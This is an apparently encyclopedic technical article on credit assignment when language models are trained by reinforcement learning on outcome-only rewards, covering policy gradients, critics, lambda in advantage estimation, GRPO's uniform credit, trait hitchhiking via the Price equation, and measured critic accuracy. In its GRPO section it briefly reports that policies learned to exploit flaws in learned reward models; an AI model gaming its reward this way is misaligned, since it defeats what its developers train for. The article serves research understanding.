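# Outcome-only rewards and misattributed credit in training language models

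## How one score becomes a push on every token

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, something scores the response, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a simple program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests.

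Most such training gives the whole response one score, after the last token. This is outcome supervision, feedback that depends only on the finished response, for example, on whether the final answer is right. The alternative is process supervision, in which people or another model judge the individual steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a prominent case of outcome supervision. DeepSeek trained a first version of its reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed format that put the reasoning between tags, without scoring the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Each step therefore used 512 scores to adjust the probabilities of as many as 33.5 million tokens. Even so, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students,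 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

One score per response can therefore teach a model a great deal. It is much less clear what else the model learns, because a response that reaches the right answer can contain a clever idea, a blunder and a lot of padding, which all receive the same score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, defines credit assignment as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for observed rewards. This problem is much older than language models, and it gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that a typical response takes about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents, which call tools and act over many turns, routinely produce more than 100,000 tokens before they receive a single score for whether the task succeeded.

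### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs states, actions and rewards, and text generation is easy to describe in these terms. In *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025), the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old one with that token appended, so the transition is deterministic. (This does not hold for an agent, because a web page or a test run returns text that the model did not write.) The reward is zero at every token except the last, where it is a single score called the terminal reward, $R$. With a right-or-wrong check, $R$ is 1 or 0.

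The policy is the language model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token in every state. During training, the policy draws tokens at random according to those probabilities, and one complete response is called a rollout. The randomness is necessary because it lets the same prompt produce some rollouts that end right and some that end wrong, and the algorithm can learn only from the difference.

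Many implementations also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from the model's starting point. Developers who train on checkable answers often switch this penalty off, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The formulas below leave it out.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise $J$, the expected terminal reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters, $\theta$, to raise it fastest:

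$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before token $t$, $a_t$ is the token the policy chose in that state, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave it, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and rollouts. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that makes this token more likely in this state. It is multiplied by $A_t$, so the update pushes the token's probability up if $A_t$ is positive and down if it is negative, with a strength set by the size of $A_t$.

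The push on each token therefore depends on which number we use for $A_t$. The crudest choice is the terminal reward. On average it gives the correct direction, but with rewards of 0 and 1 it pushes up every token of every right response and does nothing with the wrong ones, and the result varies widely from batch to batch. Subtracting a baseline reduces this variation. Lambert explains that this doesn't change the average push if the baseline depends on the state and not on the token chosen there. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so pushing them all up by the same amount cancels out.

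A particularly good choice for $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. It rests on another quantity, the value. The value of a state, $V(s_t)$, is the expected terminal reward if the policy carries on from there. With a right-or-wrong reward this is just the probability of ending right. Since adding a token leads to exactly one new state, the advantage of any token before the last is the change in value that it brings about:

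$$A(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

For the last token, $R$ takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$.

Researchers can estimate these quantities by stopping a response at some point, having the policy finish it many times, and counting how many of the continuations end in the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TPPO* for a response to a trigonometry problem. The response correctly stated that $\sin^2 x=0$ when $a=0$, then falsely claimed that $x=0$ is the only solution, and the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across that claim. In another response, a correct counting step raised the chance by 0.430. Such jumps are unusual. When Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted the changes for a set of competition problems, most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success.

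A few places in a response determine the outcome and the rest hardly matter, so true credit is very uneven. Credit is misattributed when the push on a token doesn't match the token's real effect on the expected reward.

### The critic

Restarting the policy at every token of every response would take an enormous amount of computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually uses a learned estimate instead. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A network called the critic produces PPO's learned estimate. For language models, the critic is typically another copy of the model, altered to output one number per token, $\hat V_t$, instead of next-token probabilities.

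The critic trains alongside the policy, on the same rollouts. Its training minimizes the squared error

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t)-R\right)^2$$

averaged over many responses, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. The target, $R$, has no subscript $t$. Every token of a response gets the same observed score as its target. If the answer was right, the target is 1 at the opening words, 1 just after the worst blunder and 1 at the end.

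In principle, a critic trained this way can still learn to distinguish good states from bad ones, because a squared error is smallest at the average. If a hundred rollouts passed through the same state and forty of them ended right, the best prediction there would be 0.4, which is the true value. In practice, long rollouts almost never share a state beyond their first few tokens. For nearly every state, the critic is trained on a single 0 or 1, so its estimate has to depend on that state's resemblance to others.

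Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that an accurate estimate requires knowing what earns the reward, which for a mathematics problem means the right answer, and how this particular policy is likely to continue the text. The half-finished text contains neither directly, and researchers who have tested trained critics have found large errors in the critics' estimates.

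The rest of PPO limits the size of the update. Developers often take several training steps on one batch of rollouts, which could move the policy too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio passes a limit in the desired direction, typically 1.2 for an upward push and 0.8 for a downward one, the token contributes no further push. This clipping can remove a token's push but cannot reverse its direction, which is set by the advantage estimate.

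### Lambda

There are two obvious ways to combine the critic's estimates with the one real score. One relies on the critic and takes the change in its estimate from one token to the next as the token's advantage. Write this change as

$$\delta_t=\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t \quad (t<T), \qquad \delta_T=R-\hat V_T$$

The other way is to wait and see how the response turned out. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put both into one formula with a dial, $\lambda$ (lambda), that runs from 0 to 1:

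$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

(The general version also discounts later rewards. In language-model training the discount is normally set to have no effect.) At $\lambda=0$ only the first term survives, and the push is the critic's own estimate of what the token changed. At $\lambda=1$ all the terms count in full:

$$\hat A_t=(\hat V_{t+1}-\hat V_t)+(\hat V_{t+2}-\hat V_{t+1})+\dots+(R-\hat V_T)=R-\hat V_t$$

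Each of the critic's estimates after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the observed reward minus the estimate just before the token.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades noise against systematic error. At $\lambda=1$ the pushes are correct on average however bad the critic is, because $\hat V_t$ acts only as a baseline, but they are noisy because $R$ reflects everything that happened later in the response. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise but makes the pushes systematically wrong unless the critic is exactly right. Schulman and colleagues thought systematic error was more dangerous. More samples average out noise, but a systematic error can lead training to a poor result "even with an unlimited number of samples".

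Over a long response, even a $\lambda$ close to 1 nearly eliminates the real score's direct effect on tokens far from the end. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. The real score enters the formula only through the last term, with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, and 0.95 to the hundredth power is about 0.006. A thousand tokens before the end, the weight is effectively zero. The push on a token there depends on how the critic's estimates change over the next several dozen tokens, and the actual outcome matters only through what the critic has learned from it.

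### Uniform credit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, does without a critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their scores. Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's terminal reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of $G$ responses. Suppose that four responses out of ten are right. The mean is 0.4, so before the division each token of a right response gets +0.6 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.49, stretches these to roughly +1.22 and −0.82. Some variants skip the division, and the example below skips it too. When the whole group is right, or the whole group is wrong, there is nothing to compare and no push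 from the reward.

GRPO saves the memory a critic would use and spares developers the difficulty of training one. It is also closely related to PPO. The group's mean score estimates the value at only one point, the prompt. Uniform credit is therefore what the $\lambda=1$ formula would give if the critic's estimate were sound at the prompt and stayed the same for every token.

PPO with a critic gives different tokens different pushes, but it is still outcome supervision because the critic is trained only on final scores. Process supervision adds information beyond the final score, usually from a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. GRPO can also use these step scores, in which case each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that follow. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for R1's reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps,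 because it had found that the policy learned to exploit such models' flaws in large-scale training.

### A mistake in a response that ends right

An invented example shows the difference. A policy solves a problem in four steps, each treated as one action for simplicity. Before the first step, the chance of success is 0.4. Step 1 restates the problem and leaves the chance unchanged. Step 2 finds the key idea and raises it to 0.9. Step 3 is a mistake that lowers it to 0.3. Step 4 repairs the mistake and reaches the right answer, so the terminal reward is 1.

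| Step | Chance before | Chance after | True credit | Uniform credit | Perfect critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2. Finds the key idea | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3. Makes a mistake | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| 4. Repairs it | 0.3 | 1 (right) | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

A step's true credit is the change it makes in the chance of success. Uniform credit instead gives all four steps the reward minus the prompt's average score, $1-0.4$, so it reinforces the mistake as strongly as the idea that solved the problem. Manvi and colleagues illustrate their paper with a similar example, in which a model goes wrong and later finds the correct answer, and they make the same criticism of GRPO.

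In the last column, the mistake at step 3 still gets a push upward, even though the critic has no estimation error. Just before step 3 the critic's forecast was 0.9, and the response ended right, so the outcome was 0.1 better than forecast. That 0.1 is the sum of the fall of 0.6 at step 3 and the later gain of 0.7 from the repair. At $\lambda=1$ each step gets its own true credit plus the credit of every step after it. Uniform credit also includes the earlier steps, so every step gets the total for the whole response. Schulman and colleagues described this difficulty in 2015, writing that an action's effect "is confounded with the effects of past and future actions".

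The perfect critic still gives the mistake a much smaller push than the other three steps. The push rises from +0.1 on step 3 to +0.7 on step 4, and the difference is exactly the 0.6 lost to the mistake. This update barely encourages the mistake and strongly encourages the repair, which is much better than encouraging both equally.

With a perfect critic, one could also lower $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the pushes equal the true credits, so the mistake gets −0.6. Even $\lambda=0.95$ would be low enough in a response of realistic length. If the mistake happened at a single token and the repair came a hundred tokens later, the repair would add only about 0.004 to the push on the mistake. But this relies on the critic's estimates being accurate at every token, and real critics are far from perfect.

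These numbers all describe one rollout. In other rollouts the policy makes the same mistake, never repairs it and gets the wrong answer, so training pushes the mistake's probability down. An update averages over many rollouts, and whether the errors in single samples cancel depends on the algorithm and the critic. Over many samples, the model may learn to make the mistake less often, as it should given the mistake's true credit of −0.6. It may instead learn the mistake and the repair together as a routine. Or it may keep writing step 1, which contributed nothing but got +0.6 because the final answer was right.

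## Theory: which credit errors cancel out and which accumulate

In the four-step example, the mistake at step 3 got a push of +0.1 in a response that recovered from it. Only 30% of responses do, so a perfect critic at $\lambda=1$ gives the mistake $1-0.9=+0.1$ in three cases out of ten and $0-0.9=-0.9$ in the other seven:

$$0.3\times 0.1+0.7\times(-0.9)=-0.6$$

This is exactly the mistake's true credit. The +0.1 was noise, and more rollouts average it away.

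A push matters only relative to the pushes on whatever else the policy might have written at that point. Uniform credit seems to do worse if we look only at the mistake. Its baseline is 0.4 at every step, so the average push on the mistake is only $0.3\times0.6+0.7\times(-0.4)=-0.1$. Suppose the policy makes this mistake one time in seven and otherwise always reaches the right answer, which gives the 0.9 chance of success before step 3.

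| Step 3 | Chance of success after | Average push, perfect critic | Average push, uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake (1 in 7) | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| A sound step (6 in 7) | 1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

The gap between the rows is 0.7 in both columns. Uniform credit adds 0.5 to both options, which cancels out on average. Step 1 only restates the problem, and it correctly receives an average push of $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times(-0.4)=0$.

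### Why a baseline cancels

The general proof is short. Let $b(s_t)$ be any number that depends on the text before token $t$ but not on the token the policy chooses there. Its average contribution to the policy gradient in that state is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The first step uses $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. The second uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one for all parameter values. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives essentially this argument.

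Schulman and colleagues prove, slightly more generally, that the expected gradient is correct whenever the advantage estimate is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward after the token, minus a baseline computed from what came before the token. At $\lambda=1$ these two terms are $R$ and $\hat V_t$, so the expected gradient is correct even with a bad critic.

The baseline must not contain information about the chosen token, though. Manvi and colleagues give their critic other responses to the same prompt, which is allowed, and explain why it must not be given the response it is evaluating. A critic given that response's own reward will predict $R$, so the advantage is $R-R=0$ at every token and the model has nothing to learn from. When they trained such a critic, its training error fell to zero and its estimates were uncorrelated with those of their working critic.

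GRPO doesn't strictly follow this rule, because the group's mean score includes the score of the response being judged. This is harmless, since it multiplies the average push by $1-1/G$, a 10% reduction in a group of ten, and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient when all rollouts come from the current policy, and names GRPO as an exception because of this division. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division can't reverse the average direction for any single prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts. In a large group, a prompt with success rate $p$ gets the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

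### What noise still costs

Noise that cancels on average can take a very large number of samples to cancel. Consider a token that raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.51. Its true credit is 0.01, but each push on it is about +0.5 or −0.5. After $n$ occurrences, the average push has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt n$. This error shrinks to the size of the credit after 2,500 occurrences, and to half that size after 10,000. Long responses rarely reach the same state, so most of this averaging has to happen across similar situations, through the parameters they share.

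The proof also covers only one update from a fixed policy. In a full run, each update changes which responses the policy samples next. If a mediocre method happens to succeed in the early batches, the policy uses it more and tries the alternatives less, so it gathers less evidence that one of them is better. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) showed that the choice of baseline can affect training in ways that variance does not explain. Policies could commit early to a suboptimal choice, and a baseline with lower variance sometimes led to worse results. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found something related for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update by its effect on the policy's probabilities. The variance there is unbounded with or without a baseline, but using the value as the baseline still helps because it makes the updates less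 aggressive, which keeps the probability of the best option from vanishing.

Experiments with random rewards suggest how much noise alone can change a language model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded responses by coin toss, so the rewards held no information about which answers were right. In one experiment, they trained a snapshot of the open model OLMo-2 on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with random tokens in place of the problem. The model's accuracy on real test problems started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% after 500 training steps. When the researchers removed the instruction and left only random tokens, every accuracy measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

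The best of 32 runs overstates the typical result, and the averages in a second experiment are much lower. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 snapshots on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of responses. The later snapshot started at 13.5% and gained an average of 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, although its best run reached 80%. The earlier snapshot gained an average of 0.6 and 2.9 points. The same random rewards thus had very different effects on the two snapshots. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities a model already has but rarely uses.

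Average gains above zero are consistent with the proof. Random parameter changes can average zero while their effects on accuracy do not, and a model that starts at 13.5% accuracy has much more room to rise than to fall. Clipping may also push these changes in a consistent direction. With PPO's usual limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops the increase, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Some researchers think this favours what the model already tends to write, but the role of clipping is still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the disagreement, including experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

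### Errors of the critic when lambda is below 1

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's errors do change the average push. Collecting the terms of the $\lambda$ formula shows how:

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\hat V_{t+k}+\lambda^{T-t}R-\hat V_t$$

The weights on the later estimates and on $R$ add up to one, so lowering $\lambda$ replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's estimates for the text that follows the token. At $\lambda=0.95$, a hundred tokens before the end, $R$ has a weight of only 0.006 and the critic's estimates have the other 0.994. About half the total weight falls on the next 14 tokens.

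The last term, $\hat V_t$, is a baseline and cancels. The later estimates do not, because they depend on which token the policy chose. If $e_{t+k}$ is the critic's error at a later state, its estimate minus the true value, then the average push on the token is off by

$$(1-\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t,a_t\right]$$

This bias is zero if $\lambda=1$ or if the critic is exact. It also does little harm if the critic's error is the same whichever token comes next, because a shift shared by all the options cancels like a baseline. Errors that differ between options do the damage. If a critic overrates text in a confident tone by 0.1, each choice of a confident phrase can get up to 0.1 of undeserved credit, and a larger batch reduces the noise in the estimate without removing this error.

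A critic can also do harm if its estimate doesn't change after a mistake. Suppose that in the four-step example the estimate stays at 0.9 after the mistake. At $\lambda=0$ the push on the mistake is then $0.9-0.9=0$ in every rollout, right or wrong. The penalty is applied at step 4 instead, where the average push is $0.3-0.9=-0.6$. It cancels there because it applies equally to every possible continuation, so the policy gets no signal to avoid the mistake. At $\lambda=1$ the same critic doesn't cause this problem, because the average push on the mistake is again −0.6.

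With intermediate values of $\lambda$, the push on the mistake depends on how soon afterward the critic's estimate falls. If it falls 20 tokens later, $\lambda=0.95$ passes about 36% of the drop back to the mistake, a push of roughly −0.2. If it falls 100 tokens later, the push is about −0.004.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which such errors ruined training on long written reasoning. Developers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The formula therefore predicts a bias towards stopping, because a policy that stops now receives the real reward, while one that continues receives mostly the critic's low estimates. In the paper's experiments, responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy on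 AIME fell. Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem as an accumulation of errors. The critic's estimates rise as the response nears completion, so each token adds a small positive error, and these errors add up in the advantages of the early tokens.

Before training the policy, they trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy until its error was low. They also kept $\lambda$ at 0.95 for the policy's advantages but set it to 1 for the critic's training target. This second change matters in implementations that build the critic's target from the $\lambda$ formula instead of using $R$ directly. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the final score barely affects the early targets, and the critic learns mostly from its own estimates. Schulman and colleagues had tried both kinds of target on simulated robots and noticed no difference, but their robots received a reward at every time step. With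 both changes, PPO's AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and *VAPO* (2025) adopted both.

A policy trained with $\lambda = 0.95$ still depends on the critic's accuracy, although Yuan and colleagues interpret one of their results as proof that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the policy's update. Their derivation removes only the baseline $\hat V_t$ and leaves the critic's later estimates in the formula.

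Manvi and colleagues varied both $\lambda$ and the quality of the critic in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With an ordinary critic, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0 reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.3% to 11.5%, not far above the untrained model's 9.5%. With their more accurate critic, the same change raised accuracy from 16.6% to 29.3%. The theory predicts this reversal because at $\lambda=0$ all credit before the last token comes from the critic. It is less clear why the better critic brought no gain at $\lambda=0.99$. Manvi and colleagues suggest that this setting relies mainly on the observed reward, but $0.99^{1000}$ is about 0.00004, so in a long response that reward barely affects the credit for early tokens. The experiment covered a single round of training on 1,024 responses, with a fixed critic.

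### Traits that rise with success

Training can change properties that the reward does not measure, even if the reward is correct, the critic is exact and the number of samples is unlimited. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the paper's version, the population is all possible pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and a training step changes how common each pair is.

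Let $p_k(x,y)$ be the probability of a pair at training step $k$, and let $z_k(x,y)$ be its trait score, for example 1 if the response contains a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't. The average trait level is $\bar z_k=\mathbb{E}_k[z_k]$, where $\mathbb{E}_k$ averages over pairs with the probabilities $p_k$. Let $w_k=p_{k+1}/p_k$ be the factor by which the step multiplies a pair's probability. The new probabilities also sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}_k[w_k]=1$. Averaging anything under the new policy is the same as averaging it under the old one with the weights $w_k$, which gives

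$$\begin{aligned}\bar z_{k+1}-\bar z_k&=\mathbb{E}_k[w_k z_{k+1}]-\mathbb{E}_k[z_k]\\&=\mathbb{E}_k[w_k z_k]-\mathbb{E}_k[w_k]\,\mathbb{E}_k[z_k]+\mathbb{E}_k[w_k(z_{k+1}-z_k)]\\&=\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_k,z_k)+\mathbb{E}_k[w_k\,\Delta z_k]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Delta z_k=z_{k+1}-z_k$. The covariance is positive when the step raises the probability of responses with the trait relative to those without it. The other term covers changes in the trait score of the same response. This term is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a response with a bulleted list has one whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, since training can change how the network represents the same text.

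Suppose that 40% of responses are right. Bulleted lists appear in three quarters of the right responses and a third of the wrong ones, so in half of all responses. A training step multiplies the probability of every right response by 1.15 and of every wrong one by 0.9. The share with bulleted lists becomes $0.3\times1.15+0.2\times0.9=0.525$. It rises by 2.5 percentage points even though the reward does not depend on lists. This increase equals the covariance between the probability multiplier and the presence of a list.

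A formatting habit can become more common without any misattributed credit. Imagine a policy that solves geometry problems either with coordinates or with a classical proof, and usually puts its coordinate solutions in bulleted lists. If coordinates work more often, training makes them more common, and the lists become more common too. This can happen even when the push on the formatting tokens averages exactly zero, which is their true credit. The policy is as likely as before to put a coordinate solution in a list, but it writes more coordinate solutions.

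A trait can also be reinforced because it comes before a choice that affects success. If the policy tends to use coordinates after a certain opening phrase, the phrase raises this policy's chance of success, so exact credit reinforces it even though it adds nothing to the mathematics. More accurate credit assignment would not stop either process.

Soubki and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation without a language model. They created 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs got a random quality that determined its chance of earning a reward of 1. Each pair also either had or lacked a trait that did not itself affect the reward. The researchers set how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. They ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts and eight sampled actions per prompt, and repeated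 this with five random seeds.

The trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every condition. The sum of the covariances matched the trait's course almost perfectly, but this is not independent evidence because the equation is an identity and must hold. The change in the trait is the informative result, because the reward did not depend on it. The simulation is much simpler than a language model. Each action is a single indivisible choice, so the algorithm cannot reinforce an action's quality without reinforcing its trait.

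The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the probabilities to change. A trait may become more common because it accompanies good solutions, because a biased critic overrates it, or because a few lucky rollouts contained it. All three contribute to the same covariance, so a positive covariance does not show whether the credit was correct.

The equation also can't be used to forecast a training run. Computing $w_k$ requires the probabilities after the update, so the covariance is known only once the step has happened. A trait's correlation with reward at the start suggests whether the trait will first become more or less common, but that correlation can change as the policy does. In the geometry example, once the policy uses coordinates for every problem, the choice of method can no longer make lists more common. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism.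 A forecast would also need a rule for how the covariance changes during training, which they leave to future work.

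## How accurate learned value estimates are

Researchers can check a critic with the restart method described earlier. They have the policy finish a partial response many times and compare the share of right answers with the critic's estimate. With $K$ restarts from a point whose true value is $V$, that share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

The error is largest at $V=0.5$, where it is about 0.03 with 256 restarts, 0.04 with 128 and 0.17 with 9. Near 0 or 1, almost all continuations end the same way, so a few restarts are enough.

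### Good forecasts, poor rankings

Much of the later work starts from a test that Kazemnejad and colleagues published in October 2024. They used PPO to train models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school-level math problems (GSM8K) and competition-level ones (MATH). They then measured values with 256 restarts per point.

By a standard overall measure, the critics were good. Explained variance compares a critic's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average value, $\bar V$:

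$$1-\frac{\sum_i (V_i-\hat V_i)^2}{\sum_i (V_i-\bar V)^2}$$

A perfect critic scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

Learned value estimates were much worse for telling good steps from bad ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest estimate. For most of the 7-billion-parameter model's training on MATH, the critic did so at close to the chance rate of one in five.

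A critic can have high explained variance and still fail to credit individual steps correctly, because explained variance pools points from all problems, and the chance of success differs much more between problems than it changes at most steps. Suppose half the problems are easy for the policy and half are hard. The chance of success is 0.8 at half the points in responses to easy problems and 1 at the rest, while for hard problems it is 0 at half the points and 0.2 at the rest. A critic that outputs 0.9 at every point for easy problems and 0.1 for hard ones has an explained variance of 0.94, but it gives every step zero credit because its estimate never changes within a response.

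Small errors in value estimates also matter more when assigning credit to steps than when forecasting whether a response will succeed. A step's credit is the difference between two estimates. If each is off by about 0.1 and the errors are unrelated, the difference is off by about 0.14. That error is small compared with the gap in success rates between easy and hard problems, but large compared with the effect of a typical step, which is close to zero. Because every point in a response has the same training target, a critic can remove most of its error by estimating the problem's difficulty and ignoring the steps.

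Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the critic's errors grew later in the response. They suggest that early steps resemble text the critic has already trained on, while later ones are more varied. But Manvi and colleagues measured an ordinary critic's squared error at 0.17 in the first third of responses, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last. Always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the critic did worse than that in the middle third. Their test was small, with 16 responses and eight restarts per point. Their model also wrote responses of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the earlier test, and the result of a long response may often be settled well before the end.

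### Whether a step helped or hurt

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether critics' value estimates even change in the right direction. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and examined it at five stages of training. At each stage, they had the policy generate 512 responses, then restarted it 128 times from each of nine evenly spaced points in each response. They compared the measured change in value between neighbouring points with the change in the critic's estimate.

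The two had the same sign in 50.3% of cases at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In the trigonometry response described earlier, the critic's estimate rose by 0.036 across the false claim, even though the chance of success fell by 0.992. In the other response, the critic's estimate fell across the correct counting step.

Some of the measured changes are sampling noise, which pulls even a perfect critic's score towards 50%. But noise doesn't explain the whole result. In a separate test with a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, and an ordinary critic still got just 51.2% of them right. The decline during training is harder to interpret because the two percentages describe different sets of changes. The measured value changed across 2,765 of 4,096 intervals at the first stage and only 1,991 at the last. Each interval is also a tenth of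 a response and can contain hundreds of tokens, so the test can miss a mistake that is repaired within the same interval.

### Replacing the critic with restarts

Kazemnejad and colleagues also used restarts during training. Their method, VinePPO, splits each response into steps of about a sentence or a line and restarts the policy nine times from each boundary. Every token in a step then gets credit equal to the change in success rate across that step. VinePPO uses the restarts only to estimate values, not as training data.

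VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both sets of problems, ahead of PPO and GRPO, and its lead was larger on MATH. With the smaller model, it reached PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time, although each step took almost five times as long. With the larger model, it did so in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. Accuracy rose as the number of restarts increased from one to three to nine.

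The researchers argue that this isolates the effect of credit assignment because the two methods differ only in their value estimates. But the methods also use those estimates differently. PPO ran at $\lambda=1$, the best setting in the researchers' search. VinePPO's credit corresponds to $\lambda=0$, which removes noise from later steps. At $\lambda=1$, that noise would remain even with a perfect critic. VinePPO also receives more information, because the answer checker scores every restart. The experiment is good evidence that accurate credit for steps speeds up learning, but it doesn't show how much of PPO's disadvantage came from the critic's errors.

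Restarts also take more compute in long responses, which have more points to restart from and longer continuations. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, report that measuring the values for 30 competition problems took 100 GPU-hours. They found that limiting the length of the continuations to save compute cuts off many that would have reached the right answer, so the estimated values are too low.

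### Giving the critic more to work with

Several groups have tried to improve step-level credit without so many restarts or human labels for steps. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that estimating value is difficult partly because the model must do it in a single pass through the network. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions require more sequential computation than a network of fixed depth can do in one pass, however wide it is.

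Researchers trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of a fixed policy, ten times at each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs. The researchers then trained critics that write a short analysis before giving a score from 0 to 10. Their prompt included the policy's size and recent success rate. These critics had lower errors than the ordinary ones at every size, and their errors fell as size increased.

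They were also better at choosing among candidate next steps:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In the test by Shan and colleagues, the ordinary critic beat chance, unlike in the test by Kazemnejad and colleagues. The two tests used different models, and Shan and colleagues trained their critics on a fixed policy beforehand. Even the better critic failed to pick the best of eight candidates two times out of three.

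General ability in mathematics is not enough to estimate values accurately. Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic that had a mean squared error of 0.051. When they prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 for the same estimates without further training, its error was 0.129. GPT-5 had little information about the policy whose responses it was judging.

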